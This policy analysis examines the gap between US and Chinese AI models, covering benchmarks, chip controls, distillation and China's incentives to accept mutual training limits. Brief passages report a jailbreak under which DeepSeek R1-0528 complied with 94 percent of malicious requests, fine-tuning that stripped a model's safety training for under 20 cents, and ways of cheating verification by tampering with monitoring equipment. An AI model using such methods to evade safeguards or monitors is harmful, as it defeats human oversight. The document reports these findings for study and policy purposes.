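DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, 2.3 points below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. How much time that gap represents depends on how fast American scores were rising. At hypothetical rates of 12 and 4 points a year, it would be a little over two months and about seven months, respectively. Scores tend to rise slowly when a test is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already answer almost everything except the hardest or faultiest questions. A small gap near the top of such a test can therefore take a long time to close.

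CAISI's formula also shows how easy tasks can hide a difference in ability. On its scale, V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about fourteen. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 97 percent of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 99.8 percent. A test with only the easier kind of task would therefore show a gap of under three percentage points, even though the difference in ability is the same.

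The actual results follow this pattern fairly well:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
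| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Anyone who looked only at the mathematics would call this parity. Anyone who looked at the last three rows would not.

Secrecy explains some of the contrast, because a developer can train on questions that have leaked onto the internet, or tune a model for a famous public test, but can't practise on questions it has never seen. The two software tests fit this explanation, since V4 Pro was 7 points behind on the public one and 34 behind on the one CAISI built and kept private. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the widest gap was on hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a university's training platform. Distillation may also raise a model's test scores more than its ability. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry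 heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likens it to teaching pupils to pass tests rather than fully understand the subject. V4 Pro may also have been weaker at some kinds of work.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI is not a neutral party. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda, and its mandate gives some reason to suspect one. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI describes itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder also notes that CAISI's graph shows the gap between the US and China widening, while Artificial Analysis finds it roughly constant.

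There are also technical reasons to doubt CAISI's evaluation. Outsiders can't inspect the private test on which V4 Pro did so badly. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, but V4 Pro took only one test in cybersecurity and one in abstract reasoning, so its poor result in each probably counted for much more than any of its three good results in mathematics. The cybersecurity score was an estimate from a sample of the tasks. CAISI also ran every model in the same simple software for carrying out multi-step tasks, which may suit some models better than others.

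But CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The other estimates are a better reason to believe CAISI's finding. Epoch's long-run average is seven months, the British institute also placed V4 Pro a little above GPT-5, and DeepSeek's own range goes up to six months. Discarding CAISI's work would make China look perhaps two months closer to the frontier.

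The dispute over whether the gap is widening is smaller than it appears. In its text, CAISI says only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. If both countries start improving faster, a constant eight-month lead will look wider on a graph of ability, because each month then represents more progress.

### Is the gap widening again?

For years Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China without importing them. A Commerce Department rule ended much of this on 19 November 2026. Operators outside the United States now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Some operators with existing contracts must get permission by 17 February 2027, and officials will decide case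 by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot is badly exposed because it prefers to rent computing abroad. An insider told Reuters that the gap between its major releases, usually six months, could grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

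Tighter defences against distillation add to the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the rental rule and the distillation defences affect separate stages of development. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and needs enormous computing power, so the rental rule threatens future flagships. Post-training refines the model on particular kinds of task, often using other models' answers, so the distillation defences slow the smaller updates between flagships. Anthropic claims that its new measures cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent, but Chinese developers have found other models to distil. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* relays a report that both companies relied heavily on OpenAI's model for their October releases.

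American models also improved that autumn. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). Kimi's score was 28 percent lower, less than two months after Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a difference of 3 percent. Most of the change from 3 to 28 percent is probably due to the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had rebuilt its index on 27 October, and private datasets, on which Chinese models have tended to do worse, made up most of it for the first time. The November scores therefore show a large gap, but not how much it had grown since the summer.

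The same Tom's Hardware article warns that Chinese models may fall "up to nine months" behind. It starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and projects that losing distillation and rented chips will widen the gap to nine. It doesn't cite a test or say who made the projection. One possible source is Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in which Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Doubling the middle of that range gives nine, but Tom's Hardware does not cite Khan, so the connection is a guess. A nine-month gap would be only one month longer than the one CAISI measured in April.

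Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch's measurement that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average lag since 2023. The evidence up to early December therefore supports a return to the usual lag after an unusually good summer for China, but any further widening is still a forecast. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also thinks that if the pressure pushes Chinese developers onto Chinese chips, it could leave them less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

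### Chips and computing power

The gap in hardware is much larger. Each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is also less powerful than Nvidia's Rubin R200. According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and the Nvidia chip can do 50 quadrillion when running a model. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and can move data in and out of it about five times as fast.

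A company can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. The shortage also affects finished models, and DeepSeek admitted when it released V4 Pro that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers.

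But the gap in hardware has not led to a similar gap in models. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, a figure it labels speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 120 times less, and released it four months later. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, and Kimi scored 145.1.

Sources disagree about how Chinese companies get so much from so little. Hindustan Times says they learn from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and likens them to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtake it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August, argues that Z.ai's success is "really not a distillation story". It puts the GLM-5.3 model more or less at the frontier of agentic coding, or multi-step programming work, with a third as many parameters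 as Kimi K3. If the water-skier comparison is even partly right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese progress too, once there was less to learn from, and the current lag in months would mislead anyone planning one.

The kind of parity that matters depends on the restraint. For cooperation on incidents or misuse, parity in models matters. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous however few chips its developer used to train it, and both governments have reason to discuss that danger once companies in both countries have built such a model.

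For a mutual limit on training, computing power matters more than model quality. Suppose the two countries signed Scher and colleagues' draft treaty with equally good models and today's unequal stocks of chips. Their models would stay roughly equal while the cap on training held, and far more American than Chinese hardware would sit idle or be used for other work. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could train the next generation of models sooner than China. Chinese negotiators could therefore truthfully say that their country was still behind, even though its models had caught up.

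### The lead as Washington sees it

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same month that the British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In later tests, The Decoder reported, Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI had to rely on a single benchmark of 41 tasks for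 its own preliminary estimate.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Americans have kept describing China as catching up or winning, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind. She traces that impression to other supposed advantages. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

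Qian finds the arguments that China has an advantage in electricity, talent and data weak, and says people who make them often mistake a government's ambitions for its achievements. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips and memory. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so developers in both countries pretrain on much the same material.

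Her case is harder to make about adoption. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that adoption is the most important part of the contest, because cheap, adequate models can bring a country economic and military power even if they top no rankings. He may well be right about power, but someone deciding whether American developers can slow down without losing their lead needs to know how soon a Chinese company could pass them, and download counts for Chinese models are little help in estimating that.

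When Qian visited Washington, several people told her they would be more comfortable slowing down once the United States was further ahead. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

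## Would a smaller gap make China more willing to accept limits?

A smaller gap would probably make China more willing to negotiate limits on AI, but it might not make it more willing to accept them. Chinese leaders would compare an agreement with what they expected to happen without one. If Chinese developers were catching up quickly, the leaders might see more reason to continue than to stop.

The argument that parity would make Beijing more willing to accept limits combines several claims. Near the frontier, China would lose little from a freeze, and its models would be dangerous enough to worry its own government. China would also have a say in the rules and a reason to stop other countries from catching up. These claims are all plausible, but any of them could prove wrong even if the gap closed.

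### What a freeze would cost

If Washington and Beijing froze frontier training, China would stay as far behind as it was when the freeze began. It would lose very little if the gap were two months, but much more if it were twenty. Chinese strategists have long worried about being held behind in nuclear weapons. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China’s Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, found that many of them regard American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in American superiority. Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University, gives the ban on nuclear testing as an example in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* China signed the ban after 45 tests, compared with 1,050 by the United States, and Wu argues that this held Chinese warhead design at a low technical level. Given that history, China’s leaders would find a freeze much easier to accept if Chinese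 models had nearly caught up.

But even with equal models, the Americans' larger stock of chips would give them the advantage if the freeze collapsed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Hiim and Trøan thought a deal that limited only nuclear warheads would almost certainly fail, because Chinese strategists worry just as much about American missile defences and precision weapons. A deal that limited only models might fail for a similar reason.

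A freeze also stops the side that is improving faster. Developers who have cut their lag from ten months to four may expect to catch up within a year, and perhaps to lead after that. Under a freeze they would lose that expected progress, which could easily matter more to them than being only four months behind.

### Danger from China's own models

A government has more to fear from AI once companies in its own country can build dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. If a Chinese company published the weights of a dangerous model, criminals in China could run it as easily as criminals abroad.

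Chinese safeguards have been weak, at least by American measurements. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

This worry depends on what Chinese models can do, though, and the gap measures only how they compare with American ones. If China stays eight months behind, its developers will still reach the same capabilities as the Americans, eight months later. So Beijing's worry could grow a great deal even if the gap stays the same, and closing the gap would only bring that worry forward by a few months.

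Even a frightened government could regulate its own developers without agreeing to a mutual limit with Washington. Chinese officials may also fear AI less than American researchers do. China's AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think of AI as something like electricity have little reason to cap it. But they also have little reason to see a lag of a few months as a disaster, so a somewhat unequal freeze might bother them less.

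### A say in the rules

Washington could slow down for a while and ignore Beijing if the gap were large, but not if it were small. With a small gap, China could insist on helping to draft the rules, which might make them easier for it to accept.

A country powerful enough to shape an agreement can also hold it up. In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), the American political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector explain why China sometimes helps to build an international regime (a set of shared rules and institutions), sometimes leaves the work to others and sometimes threatens to undermine it. They argue that China's choice depends on its outside options, meaning what it can get if cooperation fails, and on whether the regime can work without China.

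| China's outside options | Can the regime work without China? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Yes or no | China invests in the regime |
| Good | Yes | China accepts the regime and lets others bear the cost |
| Good | No | China threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions |

If China rejects a mutual limit on AI, its outside option is to keep racing. As the gap closes, a limit becomes unworkable without China, and racing may look more attractive to Beijing. Both changes push China towards the bottom row of the table, so Kastner and colleagues' theory predicts hard bargaining near parity. The obvious demand would be an end to chip controls. On the four-step scale, China would move to accepting limits with conditions, but Beijing might set conditions that Washington would never meet. China would be more likely to invest in a limit if it were falling behind and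 could see no way to recover.

In their later book, they argue that China's growing influence led it to cooperate less in global financial governance, where it moved from accepting the existing arrangements to obstructing them. The Graduate Institute's *E-book of the Week* (2020) summarises the book and adds that the established powers' alternatives to cooperation also matter. If American leaders think they can win the race, they will not offer much in return for Chinese cooperation.

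China also tends to keep alternatives open while it cooperates. In *China's approach to global economic governance*, Wang and Sampson (2021) expected China to keep combining work in multilateral bodies with bilateral and regional arrangements. WAICO could be such an alternative for standards and training courses, but not for a cap on frontier models.

Zhang (2022), in *China and Climate Multilateralism*, points out two weaknesses in the theory. It treats China's choices as a response to outside pressures and leaves out domestic politics. It also does not easily explain why China continued to support the Paris climate agreement after the United States withdrew, since China's outside options had not become worse. So China might still cooperate on AI from a strong position, particularly if a limit suited its domestic plans.

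Theories of power transition give another reason to doubt that parity will bring agreement. A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the state that leads it. Robert Gilpin traced such conflicts to uneven growth, which leaves the rules of the system out of line with the distribution of power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise a similar concern about AI, where a sudden advance could make each government fear that the other was about to pull away. On this view, the danger of parity depends heavily on whether the rising state is content with the rules. That gives some support to the hope of giving China a say in them, provided this happens before a confrontation.

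Most of these theorists assume that a challenger bargains with threats, allies and outside options. A challenger can also use what CAS (2020), a research centre at the University of Munich, calls rhetorical coercion, which usually means quoting a rival's professed principles against it until refusal becomes embarrassing. Beijing does something like this when it asks why a country that praises open markets will not sell chips. If China had competitive models, it would have other means of pressure and might rely less on accusing its rival of hypocrisy, so its language could soften while its terms became tougher.

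### An interest in stopping others

A country that has reached the frontier may want to keep others away from it. Wu recalls that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into the 1963 test ban to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. China might likewise come to support rules that keep the most capable AI away from terrorists, unfriendly neighbours or would-be competitors.

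Barnett's account of how models spread helps explain this interest. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to another government that every copy is gone. Any state that worries about such a model therefore has good reason to prevent its training.

But China could support a ban on spreading dangerous models and still reject any cap on its own training, as the nuclear powers kept their weapons while discouraging other countries from acquiring them. Such a ban would also require China to stop its companies from releasing their most capable models openly, which would disappoint its WAICO partners. And since no third country is close behind China in frontier AI, Beijing has little reason to hurry into a ban.

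### A condition for accepting a limit

A simple inequality brings these arguments together. It is an illustration, not a published model, and all its numbers are hypothetical. China accepts a limit if

B + v(R − D) > C + T

The letters have these meanings:

- B is the benefit that China expects from reduced risk.
- v is the value that China places on one month of gap.
- R is the gap, in months, that China expects if the race continues.
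- D is the gap, in months, that China expects under the deal.
- C is the diplomatic value of the containment claim, which China would lose by signing.
- T is the expected cost to China of American cheating.

B, C and T are measured in the same arbitrary unit, and v converts months into that unit. If R is larger than D, the deal leaves China closer to the frontier than the race would, so the middle term is positive and counts in favour of signing. If D is larger, the term is negative and counts against signing.

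T is the chance of cheating multiplied by the damage it would do. If Chinese leaders saw a one-in-five chance that Washington would cheat and put the damage at 10, T would be 2. According to Barnett, a state could cheat by hiding chips at military sites, tampering with the monitoring equipment or spreading one training run across many small data centres. He also says governments may stop trusting verification merely because they think such tricks are likely.

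Now suppose that v is 0.5, B is 3 and C + T is 4, and that Chinese models are eight months behind today.

| What China expects | R | D | B + v(R − D) | Compared with C + T | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race widens the gap; the deal is an equal freeze | 12 | 8 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 5 > 4 | Accept |
| The race nearly closes the gap; the deal is an equal freeze | 2 | 8 | 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 0 < 4 | Refuse |
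| The race leaves the gap as it is; the deal is an equal freeze | 8 | 8 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 < 4 | Refuse, unless B rises above 4 |
| The race leaves the gap as it is; the deal adds chip denial | 8 | 12 | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 < 4 | Refuse |

The present gap is the same in every row, but the total on the left ranges from 0 to 5. With these values, China signs only if it expects the deal to leave it more than two months better off than the race would, since (C + T − B) / v = (4 − 3) / 0.5 = 2.

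Shrinking the present gap would not necessarily change China's decision. If Chinese models were only two months behind and Beijing expected them to stay there, R and D would both be 2. The total would still be 3, and China would still refuse. A small gap makes a freeze more attractive only if Chinese leaders expect the gap to grow, because the freeze would then preserve a good position. If China got that close by catching up fast, they will probably expect the gap to keep shrinking.

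Chip controls can make China more or less willing to sign, depending on whether signing removes them. If Washington adds them to the deal, D rises and China loses by signing. In the first row of the table, a denial clause that still let the gap reach twelve months would cut the total from 5 to 3, and China would refuse rather than accept. If Washington imposes the controls regardless and offers to lift them as part of a deal, they raise R and leave D low, and the offer to lift them makes the deal attractive.

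A ceiling may also affect China differently from a freeze. Suppose the two governments allowed training only up to the level of the best American model. American developers would have to stop, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the same level. If D fell to zero and R stayed at eight, the total would be 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, above the 4 that China needs. The problem for Washington is that each month China gained would shorten the American lead by a month. If both governments valued a month equally, China's gain and America's loss would cancel out, leaving lower risk as their shared gain.

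### What the condition leaves out

A month's lead might matter enormously if one country were about to build a system that could design its own successors, and hardly at all if AI spread slowly through the economy. The condition assumes that China has one set of preferences and can only accept or reject limits. This leaves out Zhang's point about domestic politics and the bargaining that Kastner and colleagues predict.

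China may have less to lose politically from accepting limits than it seems. It could sign a mutual limit and still call chip controls containment, so it would not have to give up its whole claim that AI restraint is containment. Hiim and Trøan think that Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to yield to American pressure for arms talks, but harder to ignore a wider initiative among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A proposal with more sponsors might therefore be easier for Beijing to accept, even with the same terms.

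Nobody can observe R, because it is a belief about the future. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that parties are likely to disagree about its effect on the balance of power. If Beijing expects the gap to close to two months while Washington expects it to widen to twelve, each will think a freeze at eight months gives up a gain it was about to make.

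It is also hard to tell what Chinese leaders really expect. Anthropic says executives at China's leading AI companies worry that a shortage of chips will leave them further behind, while the people who call chip controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the controls work, but if it is right, Beijing may privately expect a larger R than it admits. A freeze would then be more attractive to Beijing than its confident public statements suggest.

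Even if China did accept a limit, it might have changed only its tactics. *Learning versus Adaptation*, a 1996 article on Chinese arms control by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, distinguishes between the two processes in its title. A government adapts when it pursues the same goals by different means because its circumstances have changed, and it learns when it changes the beliefs behind its policy. In the inequality, a change in R, D or T could produce adaptation, while learning would change B or v, because leaders would have come to see a shared danger or to care less about relative position.

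The difference between adapting and learning would matter after signing. If China had only adapted, it would join while falling behind and look for a way out once it could catch up, whereas if it had learned, it would have reason to stay in either case. Wu wants Chinese officials to stop seeing nuclear arms control as a means of restraining China and to recognise a shared interest in preventing war. He thinks long-running dialogues between experts help indirectly, by training specialists and giving military officers some experience of such talks. Such a change takes many years, while the gap between AI models can double or halve in a single year.

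### Would a large American lead work better?

Anthropic's May paper starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that the prospects for engagement with China on AI safety are best when "the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

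Anthropic argues that a larger lead would give the United States leverage to encourage Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and would give democracies time to set rules. In a close race, it says, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Those pressures are a reason to think that American companies and regulators would be more careful with a comfortable lead, but beyond the claim of leverage, the paper offers little reason to think that China would sign an agreement.

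Other versions of the idea spell out the bargain. Transformer describes an "entente strategy" from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian states could then share AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would face a superior military if they didn't. To accept, the Chinese government would have to agree to end Communist Party rule, which is far more than a cap on training. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, quotes a similar hope that isolated adversaries will eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". He warns that its supporters will be unpleasantly surprised.

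The inequality gives the argument some support. Suppose American models were eighteen months ahead and Beijing expected the gap to reach twenty-four. An equal freeze would give a total of 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, and China would accept. If Beijing instead expected the gap to stay at eighteen months, the total would be 3, and China would refuse. So a growing lead could bring China to agree, but a large lead that had stopped growing would not. Anthropic's favourable scenario includes a growing lead. But American leaders would have less reason to offer a freeze while their lead was growing, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that the offer would last.

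Trying to build such a lead would also affect the other side of the inequality. Wu argues that coercion only confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political tool, and notes that the first Trump administration failed to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020. If the campaign for a lead raised C + T from 4 to 6, the growing lead in the last example would no longer be enough. Talk of a race can also weaken potential allies inside China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained about the opening of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. The participant said it had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

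Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments want to use the chips to verify an agreement. He doesn't explain why, but presumably if the controls drive Chinese developers to chips made in China, monitoring built into American chips will not cover them.

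Ding's objection about timing is more damaging. Anthropic believes the decisive period will end within a few years. If AI instead takes a decade or more to affect national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, China will have time to develop its own supply of advanced chips, and the controls may encourage it to do so. The American lead could then shrink before Washington had used it to obtain anything. Ding's objection depends on AI spreading at roughly the historical pace, which he has studied closely but can't guarantee.

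He is less convincing when he questions whether a large lead would be safer. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, if teams keep information private, adding more teams increases risk at low levels of capability and reduces it at higher ones. That result is about the number of competitors, so it doesn't directly show whether two competitors are safer close together or far apart.

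Triolo raises the possibility, which the inequality omits, that China might attack rather than accept or refuse limits. He argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advance using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Either government might also think about sabotaging the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues mention a related fear, that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so make its nuclear deterrent useless. They note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. Still, Chinese leaders who feared it would see a two-year lag as more than a bargaining disadvantage. Wu says Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that they share an interest in avoiding nuclear risk until they trust their own forces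 to survive a first strike.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it. Transformer makes a similar case, noting that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power for such a project. If they are right, an open American drive for dominance could make Beijing value each month of the gap much more. It would then be keener on a freeze when it was falling behind and more determined to refuse one when it was catching up.

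Chinese models were only months behind when Washington and Beijing planned their September 2026 talks on AI risks, so getting that far evidently didn't require an American lead of one or two years. Anthropic could fairly reply that Beijing gives up very little by talking and would give up much more by accepting a cap.

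## What did DeepSeek's releases change?

DeepSeek's releases gave good reason for confidence to Chinese officials, who still complain of containment. The company, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, also showed that a Chinese firm could win users worldwide by giving its models away. American officials responded to its success with accusations and new restrictions, which made the complaint of containment easier to believe.

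### From R1 to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. On several published tests it came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. DeepSeek published the weights and charged far less than OpenAI for access. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

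R1 became a political event because DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls, which were meant to hold back models like this one. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes from R1 that export controls alone can't stop highly capable models from appearing.

The $5.6 million training cost impressed people even more, though they often misunderstood it. It covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, leaving out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. US security agencies have since argued that the figure also omits the true cost of data taken from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,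 CISA warns* (2026).

V4, released in April 2026, caused much less alarm than R1. Its main novelty was that DeepSeek had optimised it to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. American officials asserted that DeepSeek had still trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the company's technical report did not name the training hardware. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took V4 as evidence that the controls were working, and urged Washington to close the loopholes and build a lead of years. Amodei had argued after R1 that export controls mattered more than ever. Americans who favour controls have therefore drawn the same lesson from both models, although only R1 alarmed them. An official in Beijing could easily conclude that nothing China does will end the controls.

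V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, brought the best Chinese score on one general test within 3 percent of the best American score. By then the debate had shifted from what DeepSeek could build to how it had built its models.

### Denial that fails, denial that is meant

Chinese officials first treated their country's progress as proof that denying it technology fails. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough; where there is suppression, there is innovation." But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that bans on advanced chips, not money, were his company's problem.

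By September 2026 Chinese officials were emphasizing American intentions more. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the accusations were a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (*China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack*, 2026).

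A Commerce Ministry spokesperson combined the two readings the next day. The ministry accused Washington of pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power, and said the charge reflected American "anxiety" and double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made much the same argument in Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. He said China's rapid advances had made Washington anxious about its lead, and that Washington was now manufacturing a justification for sanctions.

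Together, these claims form a story in which America wants to hold China back but can't. The story is hard to disprove because people who believe it can take a good Chinese model as evidence that America is failing, and the American reaction as evidence that it is trying. As the gap between Chinese and American models shrinks, they will see more of both, so there is no obvious point at which an official who believes the story would stop telling it.

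Beijing's complaints are better evidence than its boasts of how much the controls still hurt. If the controls had failed, China would care little about ending them and would not demand much in return for a mutual limit. Yet the ministry kept bringing up computing power, and DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.

### Has confidence quietened the complaint?

Chinese officials have less need to blame containment for losing if they think China is winning. Xi's fairly mild speech in July 2026 fits that idea, but the Commerce Ministry's reply in September does not, since Chinese models were then closer to the frontier than ever on some tests. The two probably differ because Xi was addressing foreign guests, while the ministry was answering an accusation against named Chinese companies. Confidence may lead officials to raise containment less often unprompted, but it has not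 stopped them from raising it when Washington acts.

Confidence does seem to let officials accompany the complaint with both threats and offers to talk. The ministry threatened "resolute" countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms, and in the same statement offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. Whether the warning includes the word "contain" depends on the translation. The Business Times' *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) has "contain and suppress", while Xinhua's English version has only "suppress".

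### What open weights give China to lose

The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while the leading Chinese companies have mostly published their models' weights. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore restrict Chinese companies much more, even if its drafters had no country in mind. DeepSeek, for example, would have to stop publishing the weights of its best models to comply.

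The two governments could run into this problem well before they discussed a cap on training. On the sidelines of Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", The Standard reported. Such a protocol is risk management, and Beijing shares the worry behind it, but a criminal or terrorist group can simply download an open-weight model.

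Gomes doubts that restricting open weights would achieve as much as its supporters hope. He cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a closed OpenAI model with ten hostile examples, for under 20 cents. But a company that hosts a closed model can at least watch for such customers and cut them off. Gomes proposes instead to build checks into the chips that run the models and let the weights circulate freely, though he acknowledges that older chips would lack them. China might find this more acceptable than closing its models, provided the checks didn't depend on Washington.

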